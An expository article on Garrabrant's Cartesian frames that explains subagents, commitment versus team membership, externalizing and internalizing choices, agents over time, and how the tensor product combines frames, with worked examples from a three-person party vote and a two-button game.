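Replacing either frame with an equivalent one therefore does not change whether C ◃ D. If C ◃ D, C′ ≃ C and D ≃ D′, then C′ ◃ C ◃ D ◃ D′, so C′ ◃ D′.

Jack is a subagent of the pair, and the pair is a subagent of the trio, so Jack is a subagent of the trio. There are two morphisms from Jack to the pair, one for each of Kate's votes, and two from the pair to the trio, one for each of Luke's. Composing them gives four morphisms from Jack to the trio, one for each column of his frame.

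Garrabrant and colleagues intend the relation to describe larger organisations in the same way. If the personal assistant in their example is a subagent of the sales department, and the sales department is a subagent of the corporation, then the assistant is a subagent of the corporation, because the relation is transitive. The finance department is also a subagent of the corporation, but the assistant need not be a subagent of the finance department. Similarly, in the vote, Jack is a subagent of the trio, and so is the pair of Kate and Luke, but Jack is not a subagent of that pair.

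Kate is a subagent of both pairs she belongs to. Similarly, an employee could be a subagent of two departments, so the corporation need not divide into separate branches.

Subagency also differs from formal membership because it is transitive. France is a member of the United Nations, but a French citizen is not. The citizen can still be a subagent of the United Nations if the citizen's vote helps determine what France does and France helps determine what the United Nations does.

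Two frames can be subagents of each other without being equivalent. Subagency therefore lacks a property that mathematicians usually expect of a part-whole relation, namely that two things can be parts of each other only if they are the same.

### Agents that contain everything and agents that belong everywhere

Every frame C is a subagent of ⊥, because for any environment e of C, the morphism that sends each option a to a · e and sends j back to e covers e. In the umbrella example, the person and the weather are both subagents of ⊥, even though they don't work together. Every agent is therefore part of some larger agent, so the relation is informative only when we specify which one.

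The trio's frame is a copy of ⊥, because it has a single environment and eight options, one for each world. If the worlds also included the weather, the trio could no longer fully determine the world. The weather would then stop being a subagent of the trio, but Jack would remain one.

A restricted version of ⊥, written ⊥_S, has an agent that can pick any world in a set S but no others. *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* proves that C ◃ ⊥_S exactly when every world in C's matrix belongs to S. For example, the person who owns no umbrella is a subagent of an agent that chooses between nr and ns, but the person who owns one is not.

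A frame D can have every frame as a subagent without being a copy of ⊥, as long as, for each possible world w, D's agent has an option b_w that leads to w whatever the environment does. To cover an environment e of any frame C, let g send each option a of C's agent to the option for the world a · e, and let h send all of D's environments to e. Both sides of the morphism equation then equal a · e.

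In the coarse version of the vote, where the only worlds are "yes" and "no", Kate and Luke can ensure either result, so every frame over those two worlds is a subagent of theirs, even Jack's. Jack's coarse frame is identical to Kate's, so it can't show that she belongs to the pair and he doesn't. Under the currying definition, there is a game Z in which Jack's vote helps to decide what Kate and Luke do, but nobody plays it. C ◃ D therefore guarantees only that a suitable game exists mathematically. Determining whether anything in the real situation corresponds to that game may require more detailed worlds.

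Coarsening can create a subagent relation in this way, but it cannot destroy one. The maps that form a morphism between two detailed frames also form a morphism between the coarse ones, and they still reach the same environments.

At the other extreme, a subagent can have no influence at all. An agent with a single option, whose environment can produce any world in a set S, is a subagent of D exactly when the rows of D that contain only worlds in S together include every world in S. The coalition with no members has a frame of this kind, with one row and eight columns, so S is the set of all eight worlds. All eight appear in Jack's frame, so the empty coalition is a subagent of Jack. The chain from Jack to the pair to the trio can therefore start with the empty coalition.

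A still more extreme case is the frame ⊤, or "top", which has one agent option and no environments. Its matrix is a single row with no columns, so it contains no worlds. It is a subagent of every frame because it has no environments to cover. There is also a morphism from every frame to ⊤, because there are no environments in which the morphism equation could fail. By the usual reading of morphisms, this makes ⊤'s agent at least as strong as every agent, even though it is also a subagent of every agent.

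### A stricter notion from category theory

Category theory, which studies mathematical objects through the morphisms between them, has a standard notion of part called a subobject. A subobject of D is, roughly, an object C together with a monomorphism from C to D, a morphism that acts as an inclusion. In the comments on *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, a reader with experience in category theory worked out that a morphism (g, h) between Cartesian frames is a monomorphism if g never sends two different options to the same option and h reaches every environment of C. The reader pointed out that the subobject notion is stricter than Garrabrant's definition and asked how the two compare.

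Every subobject is a subagent, because a single h that reaches all of E satisfies the covering definition. But not every subagent is a subobject. For example, ⊤ is a subagent of every frame, but it has no morphism to a typical frame, so it is not a subobject of that frame.

The stricter notion would exclude the degenerate case ⊤, but it would also exclude Jack. Neither morphism from his frame to the pair's reaches all four of his environments, because each fixes Kate's vote. Adding duplicate columns to the pair's frame would give h more inputs, but it would not let a single morphism cover both of Kate's votes. Similarly, the midfielder is not a subobject of her team, because each morphism fixes what the striker does.

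The reader described the agent of a subobject as having a subset of the larger agent's options and perhaps being unable to tell some of its environments apart. This fits a driver who rules out every road except the highway. She has one of her original three options, and the weather no longer affects her result, so her three columns collapse into one. The reader suspected that Garrabrant chose the word "subagent" over "subframe" to avoid the stricter concept, and thought that monomorphisms might still be useful elsewhere in the theory. But defining a part as a subobject would include the driver who gives up a road and exclude the player on a team, whose teammates can vary independently of the rivals.

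## Team members, committed agents and the choices they give up

The driver who rules out a road and the midfielder on a team both meet the general definition of a subagent. The driver has lost an option but faces the same weather. The midfielder's team can still do everything it could do, but she chooses only part of what it does, and her teammates choose the rest. Because of this difference, Garrabrant defined the two relations separately, calling the driver an additive subagent of her earlier self and the midfielder a multiplicative subagent of her team.

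### Having fewer options and sharing options

C is an additive subagent of D, written C ◃+ D, if deleting some of the options of D's agent gives C, ignoring duplicate rows and columns. Formally, there must be a set Y of options with a subset X, a set Z of environments, and a function f that gives a world for each option in Y and each environment in Z. D must be equivalent to the frame with rows Y, columns Z and cells filled in by f, and C must be equivalent to the frame that keeps only the rows in X. When the driver rules out the country road, Y contains all three roads, X contains only the seaside road and the highway, and Z contains the possible weather conditions.

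C is a multiplicative subagent of D, written C ◃× D, if three choices, x from X, y from Y and z from Z, together determine the world f(x, y, z), and D's agent makes the first two while C's agent makes only the first. In symbols,

D ≃ (X × Y, Z, •) and C ≃ (X, Y × Z, ⋄),

and the cell for x, y and z contains f(x, y, z) in both frames. For Jack and the pair he forms with Kate, X contains Jack's votes, Y contains Kate's and Z contains Luke's.

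| | agent's options | environment's options |
|---|---|---|
| **agent before a commitment** | Y | Z |
| **agent after the commitment** | X, a part of Y | Z |
| **team** | X × Y | Z |
| **team member** | X | Y × Z |

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the names "additive" and "multiplicative" by how we recover the larger agent from the subagent. We add the missing road to the driver's two to recover the original three, and we multiply Jack's two votes by Kate's two to get the pair's four options. Garrabrant also describes multiplicative subagents as having less refined options. "Jack for" is less refined than any of the pair's options because it leaves open whether the pair ends up with "Jack and Kate for" or "only Jack for".

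Garrabrant calls the rest of the larger agent a brother if the subagent is additive and a sister if it is multiplicative. If a person commits to carrying an umbrella, her brother is the version of her that committed to leaving it at home. She can make only one of these commitments. A midfielder's sister is the rest of her team, who play in the same match as she does.

We can also state both definitions in terms of the game from the general definition, in which C's agent helps decide what D's agent does. We now call that game M, because Z stands for a set here. C is a subagent of D if C ≃ D°(M) for some M. It is an additive subagent if M can be chosen to have only one environment option, so that C's agent alone decides which option D's agent takes. It is a multiplicative subagent if M can be chosen so that every option of D's agent appears in its matrix. The driver's game has only one environment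 option, and the midfielder's game contains both of her team's options.

The definitions are easiest to check in terms of morphisms. C is an additive subagent of D if a single morphism from C to D reaches each column of C or a duplicate of that column. C is a multiplicative subagent of D if the morphisms from C to D together reach every column of C and every row of D. Jack's two morphisms to the pair together reach all four of his columns and all four of the pair's rows, so he is a multiplicative subagent. He is not an additive one, because each morphism reaches only two of his columns. The driver is not a multiplicative subagent of her earlier self, because the row for the country road contains a 6, which does not appear in her new frame, so no morphism can reach that row.

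The single covering morphism that Garrabrant and colleagues mention in their appendix characterises additive subagents, not subagents in general. Subobjects, the stricter notion of part from category theory, also represent commitment. Suppose C has no duplicates and one morphism (g, h) reaches all its columns. If g sent two of C's options to the same option of D, their rows in C would be identical, so g must send different options of C to different options of D. The additive subagents of D that have no duplicates are therefore exactly its subobjects that have none.

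A commitment can remove possible worlds, as the driver's commitment removes 6. Team membership always leaves the set of possible worlds unchanged, because the member's matrix and the team's matrix both contain exactly the values of f.

Membership is also symmetrical between agents and environments, in the sense that C ◃× D exactly when D\* ◃× C\*. For example, Jack is a member of the pair he forms with Kate. That pair's whole environment is Luke, and Jack's whole environment is the pair of Kate and Luke, so Luke is a member of the pair he forms with Kate. Commitment lacks this symmetry. The weather facing a driver with three roads is not a subagent of the weather facing a driver with two, because the smaller frame again contains no 6.

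### Splitting a subagent relation into two steps

An agent can be a subagent without being a team member or a committed agent. In Garrabrant's example, a group of children decides whether to play baseball or football against another group. Suppose the group is just Alice and Bob. In baseball, they can bunt or swing. In football, they attack if Alice passes forward and Bob runs, and otherwise they hold the ball.

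Before the children choose a game, the group has four options: bunt, swing, attack and hold. Choosing football removes bunt and swing, so the football team is an additive subagent of the undecided group. Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of the football team. She is therefore a subagent of the undecided group, but not an additive one, because Bob's choice also affects what the group does. She is not a multiplicative one either, because nothing she and Bob do on the football pitch leads to a bunt. Alice the baseball player would have different options and a different environment, so she needs a separate frame.

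Garrabrant proves that every subagent relation splits in this way. The decomposition theorem states that C₀ ◃ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that

C₀ ◃× C₂ ◃+ C₁.

In the example, C₀ is Alice the football player, C₂ is the football team and C₁ is the undecided group.

To prove the theorem, suppose first that C₀ ◃ C₁. By the general definition, there is a game M whose outcomes are options of C₁'s agent, with C₀ ≃ C₁°(M). Let C₂ be the frame left after deleting every row of C₁ that does not appear as an outcome of M. Since we only deleted options, C₂ ◃+ C₁.

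It remains to show that C₀ ◃× C₂. To fill in a cell of C₁°(M), we look up an outcome of M and then find that outcome's row in C₁. We never use the deleted rows, so C₂°(M) is the same matrix as C₁°(M), and C₀ ≃ C₂°(M). Every option of C₂'s agent appears in M, because we kept only those that do. These two conditions define a multiplicative subagent, so C₀ ◃× C₂.

Conversely, if C₀ ◃× C₂ ◃+ C₁, then C₀ ◃ C₂ and C₂ ◃ C₁, because ◃× and ◃+ are both special cases of ◃. Since ◃ is transitive, C₀ ◃ C₁.

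For Alice, M is the game in which she passes and Bob runs or stays. Its outcomes are "attack" and "hold", so the proof deletes "bunt" and "swing" and recovers the football team.

Garrabrant proves a similar theorem about morphisms, using the environment's counterpart of committing. This is called assuming, and it deletes columns. There is a morphism from C₀ to C₁ exactly when deleting columns from C₀ and then adding rows gives C₁, up to duplicates. Given a morphism (g, h), the frame between these two steps has C₀'s agent options and C₁'s environment options. Its world for agent option a and environment option f is a · h(f), which is in a column of C₀. This equals g(a) ⋆ f, which is in a row of C₁.

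A morphism means that the second agent is at least as strong as the first, so an agent can gain strength only by having more options or fewer environments to worry about. In the meteor example, if we assume that there is no meteor, the person again controls whether she has an umbrella.

### Whether membership and commitment are one concept

Garrabrant's claim that membership and commitment are primarily one concept has some support beyond the simplicity of the general definition. That definition is not two separate conditions joined by "or". Because the general relation is transitive, a chain such as the one from Alice to the undecided group can mix the two kinds. The decomposition theorem also shows that the definition covers only combinations of them.

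Someone who thinks there are two concepts could accept all of this and treat "subagent" as a convenient word for a member of an agent that may have made a commitment. The theorem would then explain why the word is convenient. The proof doesn't show that the general relation is more basic than the two special ones.

The steps in the theorem also don't have to match anything that happened. Garrabrant grants that the split is natural for the children and may be less so elsewhere. The steps can even go in the opposite order. Suppose Alice had four options besides her two football ones, one each to make the group bunt, swing, attack or hold whatever Bob chooses. This Alice can lead the undecided group to any of its options, so she is a multiplicative subagent of it. If she then commits to using only her two football options, she becomes the ordinary Alice. The same construction works for every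 subagent that has at least one environment option. The mathematics therefore also fits a story in which Alice could once dictate to the group and gave that power up, although this never happened.

Calling the relation a "commitment" is partly an interpretation. A landslide that closes the country road removes the same row from the frame's matrix as the driver's decision never to use it. Garrabrant points out that the word suggests a deliberate act at a particular time, whereas the formal relation fits many other situations.

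The everyday idea of a part also fits team membership better than commitment, because a midfielder and her team exist at the same time. Garrabrant describes someone who makes a commitment as replacing themselves with a weaker agent, so the committed agent exists only after the uncommitted one is gone. Cartesian frames include no information about when an agent exists, so the definition of a subagent does not distinguish between the two cases.

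Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who summarised the theory for the *Alignment Newsletter*, explained the two special relations but left out the general definition as too unintuitive. In both explanations he compares the larger agent to a supervisor, which brings out a resemblance between the relations. The supervisor of a team controls all the members together, while the supervisor in the additive case picks which one of several agents will act. This resemblance makes it reasonable to use one name and one set of theorems for both relations, but it does not show that the driver who has ruled out a road is part of her earlier self in the way a midfielder is part of a team.

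### Moving a choice into the environment

The definitions above compare two existing frames, but Garrabrant also defined operations that build a subagent from a single frame. Committing keeps some of the agent's options and deletes the rest. If the agent commits to a property of the world, it keeps only the options that ensure that property. Jack and Kate can commit to having a party, which leaves them only the option in which both vote for it. If Jack alone tried to commit to a party, his frame would have no rows left, because neither of his votes ensures one.

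Externalizing keeps every option but moves part of the choice between them into the environment. Let C = (A, E, ·), and let B be a partition of A, which puts each of the agent's options in exactly one group. We can split the agent's choice into two choices, which group to use and which option to take from each group. A plan for the second choice is a function q : B → A that picks one option q(b) from each group b. Let A/B be the set of all these plans. If the plan is q and the group is b, the agent takes the option q(b).

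We can externalize either choice. Externalizing the choice of group gives the frame (A/B, B × E, ⋆), where

q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

Externalizing the choice within each group gives (B, A/B × E, ⋄), where

b ⋄ (q, e) = q(b) · e.

Both frames are multiplicative subagents of C, and they are sisters.

Rohin Shah's example is a person, Alice, who decides whether to cook or eat out and then picks a recipe or a restaurant. Suppose that she can cook curry or an omelette and can eat at a pizzeria or a noodle bar. Her own frame has four options and one environment option, since nothing else affects her dinner. The two groups are "cook" and "eat out". If we externalize the choice between them, the remaining agent needs a plan for each case:

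| | cook | eat out |
|---|---|---|
| **curry or pizzeria** | curry | pizzeria |
| **curry or noodle bar** | curry | noodle bar |
| **omelette or pizzeria** | omelette | pizzeria |
| **omelette or noodle bar** | omelette | noodle bar |

Shah interprets this agent as the part of Alice's mind that carries out whatever goal a higher-level planner sets. If we instead externalize the choice of recipe and restaurant, the agent that remains is the planner:

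| | curry or pizzeria | curry or noodle bar | omelette or pizzeria | omelette or noodle bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cook** | curry | curry | omelette | omelette |
| **eat out** | pizzeria | noodle bar | pizzeria | noodle bar |

The two matrices are transposes of each other because Alice's original environment had only one option. The eight combinations of plan and category produce only four dinners. Each dinner appears twice, because the restaurant in Alice's plan doesn't matter if she cooks, and the recipe doesn't matter if she eats out. Deleting the duplicates leaves her four original options.

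The agent that carries out goals has four options, as many as Alice, but it is weaker. Alice can ensure that she has curry, while this part of her can ensure only that if she cooks, she has curry.

Externalizing Alice's choice of category also differs from having her commit to eating out. The commitment leaves her with two options, the pizzeria and the noodle bar, and rules out curry. When we externalize the choice, curry remains possible, but something outside the agent has to select "cook" first.

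Because a plan picks an option from every group, externalizing lets the remaining agent respond to the choice it has lost. For example, if we sort Jack and Kate's joint options into two groups by Jack's vote and externalize the choice of group, the remaining agent has four plans: vote for the party, vote against it, match Jack's vote, or do the opposite. Kate would have these options if she voted after seeing Jack's vote, but in the original example they vote at the same time and she has only two.

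Both versions of Kate are multiplicative subagents of the pair, and the pair's frame is the same whichever version is real. Externalizing therefore produces a possible member of the team, but not necessarily an actual one. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the operation with a team in which Player 1 narrows the team's options and Player 2's act then settles the outcome. This example fits players who act in turn better than players who act simultaneously.

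### Moving a choice into the agent

Internalizing works in the other direction. We sort the environment's options into groups with a partition F of E and move the choice of group into the agent. The new frame is (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where

(f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f).

The agent now chooses a group f as well as its old option a, and the environment needs only a plan q that picks an option from each group. The original agent is a multiplicative subagent of the new one. We can also internalize the choice within each group and leave the choice of group outside.

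To move a property of the world across the boundary between agent and environment, we group options by that property. To externalize whether Alice cooks, we group together the agent's options that give the same answer in every environment. To internalize it, we group together the environment's options that give the same answer for every option of the agent. If we start with the part of Alice that carries out goals and internalize the choice between cooking and eating out, we get Alice's original frame back after deleting duplicates.

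Garrabrant and colleagues call internalizing the inverse of externalizing, but Rohin Shah points out that this isn't always true. For the person who decides whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather, externalizing whether it rains leaves the frame unchanged, with two options and two environments. Her two options agree about rain in every environment, so they form a single group, and there is no choice between groups to move to the environment.

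Now internalize whether it rains. The environment options "rain" and "sun" form separate groups, so the agent chooses between them as well as choosing whether to carry an umbrella. The result has four options and a single environment:

| | the only environment |
|---|---|
| **umbrella and rain** | ur |
| **umbrella and sun** | us |
| **no umbrella and rain** | nr |
| **no umbrella and sun** | ns |

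This agent controls the weather, which the person never did. Internalizing gives the agent a choice regardless of who had it before, whereas externalizing moves a choice to the environment only if the agent has it.

If we externalize rain once more, the new agent has four plans, one for each way to pair a decision for rain with a decision for sun. These are the policies of someone who sees the weather before she leaves, so moving rain into the agent and out again has added the policies that depend on the weather.

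An agent observes a property if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that acts like the first when the property holds and like the second when it does not. Garrabrant proves that an agent observes a property exactly when internalizing the property and then externalizing it returns the original frame, up to duplicates. The person who sees the weather meets this condition, unlike the person who does not see it.

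### One person at different times

Cartesian frames have no built-in notion of time, but we can let each possible world be a complete history. Garrabrant then represents a moment by grouping the histories that agree up to that point. We describe the agent from that moment on by externalizing everything its earlier choices have settled.

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe picks the second and Yosef picks the third, each seeing the digits already chosen. Yosef's frame at the start has eight options and four environments:

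| | Zoe picks 0 | Zoe picks 1 | Zoe copies the first digit | Zoe reverses the first digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, then 0** | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| **0, then 1** | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| **0, then copy Zoe** | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| **0, then reverse Zoe** | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| **1, then 0** | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| **1, then 1** | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| **1, then copy Zoe** | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
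| **1, then reverse Zoe** | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef does not observe the second digit in this frame, although he sees it before his last move. To observe it, he would need an option that acts like "0, then 0" if the second digit is 0 and like "1, then 0" if it is 1. That option would make his first digit depend on a digit that Zoe has not yet chosen. If Zoe reverses his first digit, the option is contradictory, because it requires the first two digits to match.

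To describe Yosef after his first move, we externalize the first digit. His eight options fall into two groups of four, so he has 4 × 4 = 16 plans. The environment now consists of the first digit and Zoe's strategy, which can combine in eight ways. Only the first two digits affect what happens next, so half of these combinations are duplicates. Removing them leaves the later Yosef with sixteen options and four environments.

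He has more options after losing a choice because the first digit now belongs to the environment, so he needs a plan for both possibilities. When he picked that digit himself, each option had to specify only what he would do after the digit he picked. Each of the sixteen plans assigns a third digit to each of the four possible beginnings, 00, 01, 10 and 11. One plan picks the digit that makes the number of 1s even, which leads to 000, 011, 101 or 110.

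These plans include every way to respond to the first two digits, so the later Yosef observes both of them. But he can ensure and control far less than before. The eight possible numbers have 256 subsets, which gives the following counts:

| | options × environments | sets he ensures | sets he controls | digits he observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **at the start** | 8 × 4 | 207 | 162 | none |
| **after the first digit** | 16 × 4 | 81 | 16 | first and second |
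| **after the third digit** | 1 × 8 | 1 | 0 | all three |

At the start, there are only four properties that Yosef can neither ensure nor prevent: that the second digit is 0, that it is 1, that it matches the first digit, and that it differs from it. Zoe determines all four. Once Yosef has only the third digit to choose, he can ensure that the number is in a set only if the set contains at least one number for each of the four possible pairs of first two digits. After he has chosen the third digit, he has one option left. He then trivially observes every digit, because he has no two different options to combine.

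Yosef gives up nothing while Zoe chooses, so the moment after her move needs no row. His frame after the first digit already represents him as having one decision left, which he makes after she moves.

Garrabrant proves in general that, as time passes, an agent never gains control of a property and never stops observing one. It never gains control because, if a later self has an option that ensures a property, the property holds whatever the earlier choices were. The earlier self could have made any of those choices and then taken the same option, so it could ensure the property too. The same is true of preventing a property, and therefore of controlling it.

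If an agent observes a property at the start, a later self also observes it. Let q₀ and q₁ be any two plans of the later self. For each group b, the agent has an option that acts like q₀(b) if the property holds and like q₁(b) if it does not. In every environment, this option leads to the same world as q₀(b) or q₁(b), so it agrees with them about everything settled so far and belongs to b. Taking this option from each group gives the later self a plan that acts like q₀ if the property holds and like q₁ if it does not, as observation requires.

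Rohin Shah describes chess in the same way. Before the game, Alice, who plays white, does not observe Bob's first move, because her own first move cannot depend on it. Once we externalize her first move, her remaining decisions can depend on Bob's first move. By her third move, she no longer controls her first two moves, but she observes Bob's first two.

Each later self is a multiplicative subagent of every earlier self, so the formalism represents a person over time as a team. At the start, Yosef is a team of someone who picks the first digit and someone who picks the third. The later frame covers everything Yosef has yet to decide, not just what he does at a single instant. A separate agent for each moment could instead be represented by the sisters of these later selves, which make only the choices that fall between one moment and the next.

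We could instead treat Yosef's first move as a commitment. If he picks 0, we delete the four rows that start with 1, leaving four options. Two pairs of columns then become identical, so only two environments remain. This committed Yosef is an additive subagent of Yosef at the start, and he also observes the second digit. The difference is that numbers beginning with 1 are no longer possible.

Garrabrant considers externalizing the better-motivated way to represent time because it keeps those numbers as possible worlds and only distinguishes them from the others. In this example, we can get from one description to the other by making an assumption. If we take the frame with sixteen options, delete the two columns in which the first digit is 1, and remove the duplicate rows, we get the committed Yosef.

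## Rebuilding a group from the frames of its members

Every frame in the vote came from a single rule that turns the votes of Jack, Kate and Luke into a world. Suppose we don't have this rule and know only Jack's and Kate's frames. To find out what the two could do together, we have to build the pair's frame from these two matrices.

### How the tensor combines two frames

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* introduces the tensor, written ⊗, for this purpose. If C is Alice's frame and D is Bob's, then C ⊗ D describes a team that freely chooses what both of them do. It does not establish whether the real Alice and Bob could coordinate in this way.

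Let C = (A, E, ·) be Alice's frame and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Bob's, both over the same set W of possible worlds. The team's options are the pairs (a, b), with a from A and b from B. Its environments are harder to find because they have to leave both Alice's and Bob's choices open. Each environment in E settles everything except Alice's choice, including what Bob does, and each environment in F likewise includes what Alice does.

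Starting from Alice's frame, we can leave Bob's choice open by using a function h : B → E, which gives Alice a complete environment for each thing Bob might do. Starting from Bob's frame, we need a function g : A → F, which gives Bob a complete environment for each thing Alice might do. Both functions are supposed to describe the same situation, so they must lead to the same world:

a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for every a in A and b in B.

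A pair (g, h) that meets this condition is an environment for the team, and the world that results from (a, b) is the common value of the two sides.

The condition is the morphism equation for maps from C to D\*, the dual of Bob's frame, in which everything outside Bob is the agent. Each environment for the team is therefore a way for Alice to take part in Bob's environment. Writing hom(C, D\*) for the set of all morphisms from C to D\*, the definition is

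C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D\*), ⋄), where (a, b) ⋄ (g, h) = a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a).

For small frames, we can find the team's environments by filling in a grid with a row for each of Alice's options and a column for each of Bob's. Each cell contains the world that the pair of choices produces. Every column of the grid must match some column of Alice's matrix, because it lists what her options lead to when Bob's choice and everything else are fixed. Every row must match some column of Bob's matrix for the same reason. If neither matrix has duplicate columns, the grids that meet both conditions correspond exactly to the team's environments.

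This works like a crossword in which the words across come from one fixed list and the words down from another. Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist who studied Chu spaces, came up with the comparison. *On Vaughan Pratt's crossword problem* (Bergman and Nielsen, 2015) examines the version in which the cells contain 0s and 1s and both directions use the same list. The tensor is a standard operation on Chu spaces, and *Communication protocols and QECCs from the perspective of TQFT, Part I* (2023) also calls it "orthocurrence".

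### The detailed vote

Kate's environment consists of Jack's and Luke's votes, so the dual of her frame is the frame for Jack and Luke. The environments of Jack ⊗ Kate are therefore the morphisms from Jack's frame to the frame for Jack and Luke. There are two, one for each of Luke's votes:

| | Luke against | Luke for |
|---|---|---|
| **g(Jack for)** | only Jack for | Jack and Luke for |
| **g(Jack against)** | neither Jack nor Luke for | only Luke for |
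| **h(Kate for)** | only Kate for | Kate and Luke for |
| **h(Kate against)** | neither Kate nor Luke for | only Luke for |

Suppose Jack and Kate both vote for the party in the first of these environments. In Jack's frame, "Jack for" and "only Kate for" lead to JK. In Kate's frame, "Kate for" and "only Jack for" also lead to JK. Filling in the other cells in the same way gives the pair's frame, a matrix with four rows and two columns.

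The tensor works here because each world records all three votes. More generally, let x be Alice's choice, y Bob's choice and z everything else, and suppose that every combination leads to a different world f(x, y, z). The cell for x and y comes from row x of Alice's matrix and row y of Bob's, so it must contain a world in which Alice chose x and Bob chose y. That world is f(x, y, z) for some z. Each column of the grid is a column of Alice's matrix, where z is constant, and each row of the grid is a column of Bob's matrix, where z is also constant. The whole grid therefore has a single z, and the team has one environment for each z, as it should.

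We can also add a third member. Combining the detailed frames of Jack, Kate and Luke gives the trio's frame, with eight options and one environment. We can combine the members in any order because the tensor is commutative and associative.

### Majority rule

The tensor no longer recovers the pair if worlds differ only in whether there is a party. Jack's frame then has three columns, one where there is no party however he votes, one where his vote decides, and one where there is a party however he votes. Kate's frame is identical.

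An environment for the two of them is now a two-by-two grid filled with "yes" and "no". There are sixteen such grids. The members' frames rule out any grid in which someone's vote for the party would prevent it, because neither frame has a column in which voting for leads to "no" and voting against leads to "yes". Six grids remain:

| | never | both needed | Jack decides | Kate decides | either suffices | always |
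|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **both for** | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **only Jack for** | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **only Kate for** | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **neither for** | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Under majority rule, only two of these can occur. If Luke votes against the party, it happens only if Jack and Kate both vote for it. If Luke votes for it, one more vote is enough. Garrabrant (2020) calls the other four spurious environments in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*. They fit the two matrices but not the situation we meant to describe.

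Jack and Kate form a majority, so they actually control whether there is a party. But with these extra columns, every row of the tensor contains both a "yes" and a "no", so in the tensor the pair can neither ensure a party nor prevent one.

Superadditivity, the rule for what separate groups can force by acting together, also cannot establish the pair's power at this level of detail. The tensor always satisfies this rule. If Alice's option a ensures X and Bob's option b ensures Y, then (a, b) ensures X ∩ Y, because the resulting world is in both row a of her matrix and row b of his.

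The number of spurious environments grows quickly with the size of the group. Combining the coarse frames of all three voters gives twenty environments, one for each voting rule under which a vote for the party never prevents it. Majority rule is one of these, and it is the only environment the real trio has, because nobody is left outside the group. A fourth member with the same three-column frame would raise the number to 168.

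We therefore recover the pair only if we combine Jack's and Kate's detailed frames before coarsening the result, which gives the correct frame with two environments. If we coarsen their frames first, the combined frame has six environments.

### A vote in which all six environments occur

The calculation is right to include the four extra environments, because they all occur in some situations where the members' frames are the same. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives an example. Jack, Kate and Luke vote as before, and then someone flips a coin. If it lands heads, the majority wins. If it lands tails, one of the three voters is picked at random, and there is a party exactly when that person voted for it.

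Each of the six columns now has an explanation:

| environment | how it arises |
|---|---|
| **never** | Luke is dictator and voted against |
| **both needed** | the majority decides and Luke voted against |
| **Jack decides** | Jack is dictator |
| **Kate decides** | Kate is dictator |
| **either suffices** | the majority decides and Luke voted for |
| **always** | Luke is dictator and voted for |

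Jack's frame is the same as under ordinary majority rule once we delete duplicate columns. His vote decides the result when he is dictator, or when the coin lands heads and the other two split. Otherwise the result is "yes" or "no" whatever he does. The same is true of Kate's frame. No operation that uses only these two frames could give the right answer for both votes, because its inputs would be the same. The tensor gives the right answer for the vote with the coin.

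### The game with two buttons

Garrabrant also gives an example with a single spurious environment. Two players each have a button that destroys the Earth, and it takes only one press. Each player has this frame:

| | other player presses | other player doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| **press** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **don't press** | destroyed | survives |

If nobody else has a button, the frame for the two players together should have one environment. Their tensor has two:

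| | nobody else acts | Earth destroyed regardless |
|---|---|---|
| **both press** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **only the first presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **only the second presses** | destroyed | destroyed |
| **neither presses** | survives | destroyed |

The first three rows must read "destroyed" because either player can ensure that result by pressing. In the last row, both results fit the players' matrices. The first player's matrix has a column in which the Earth ends even if that player doesn't press. This column represents a press by the second player, but the matrix doesn't record that. The tensor therefore allows the same column when the second player doesn't press, as if a third player had pressed a button. If the game had three players, the tensor would be the correct frame for two of them.

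The real pair controls whether the Earth survives, but the pair in the tensor can ensure only its destruction. We can remove the extra column by including in each world which of the two players pressed. Each combination of choices then leads to a different world, and the tensor has a single environment, as it should.

### Deleting spurious environments

When we want to keep the coarse worlds, we can delete the columns that don't belong. Garrabrant defines a sub-tensor of C and D as a tensor with some of its environments removed, but not too many. Let X be the set of environments that we keep, and let • be the tensor's rule restricted to them. The result, (A × B, X, •), is a sub-tensor if

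C ≃ (A, B × X, •_C) and D ≃ (B, A × X, •_D),

where a •_C (b, x) and b •_D (a, x) both equal (a, b) • x. The frame (A, B × X, •_C) is what we get by moving Bob's choice out of the team and back into the environment. It has to match the frame we started with for Alice, and the corresponding frame has to match the one we started with for Bob. For finite frames, this means that every column of each member's matrix must still appear somewhere.

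In the button game we can keep both columns, either one, or neither. Keeping both gives a sub-tensor that is the game with outside interference, and keeping only "nobody else acts" gives one that is the game without it. The other two selections aren't sub-tensors because the Earth never survives in them, so they can't reproduce a player's frame.

In the party example, keeping the environments "both needed" and "either suffices" gives a sub-tensor. Under "both needed", Jack's vote decides if Kate votes for the party, and there is no party if she votes against it. Under "either suffices", there is a party if Kate votes for it, and Jack's vote decides if she votes against it. All three of Jack's columns therefore appear, and so do Kate's, because swapping Jack and Kate leaves both environments unchanged.

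Keeping "Jack decides" and "Kate decides" also works. "Jack decides" gives the column in which Jack's vote decides, and "Kate decides" gives the other two columns, since Kate alone then settles whether there is a party. The same argument with the names swapped recovers Kate's frame.

Altogether, 40 of the 64 possible selections of columns qualify. They include teams with very different powers:

| environments kept | a voting rule that fits | Jack and Kate's power over the party |
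|---|---|---|
| **both needed, either suffices** | the majority of Jack, Kate and Luke decides | control |
| **Jack decides, Kate decides** | a coin toss picks Jack or Kate, whose vote then settles it | control |
| **both needed, always** | Luke can order a party, but otherwise Jack and Kate must both vote for it | ensure only |
| **never, either suffices** | Luke can veto the party, but otherwise one vote from Jack or Kate is enough | prevent only |
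| **all six** | the vote with the coin and the dictator | neither |

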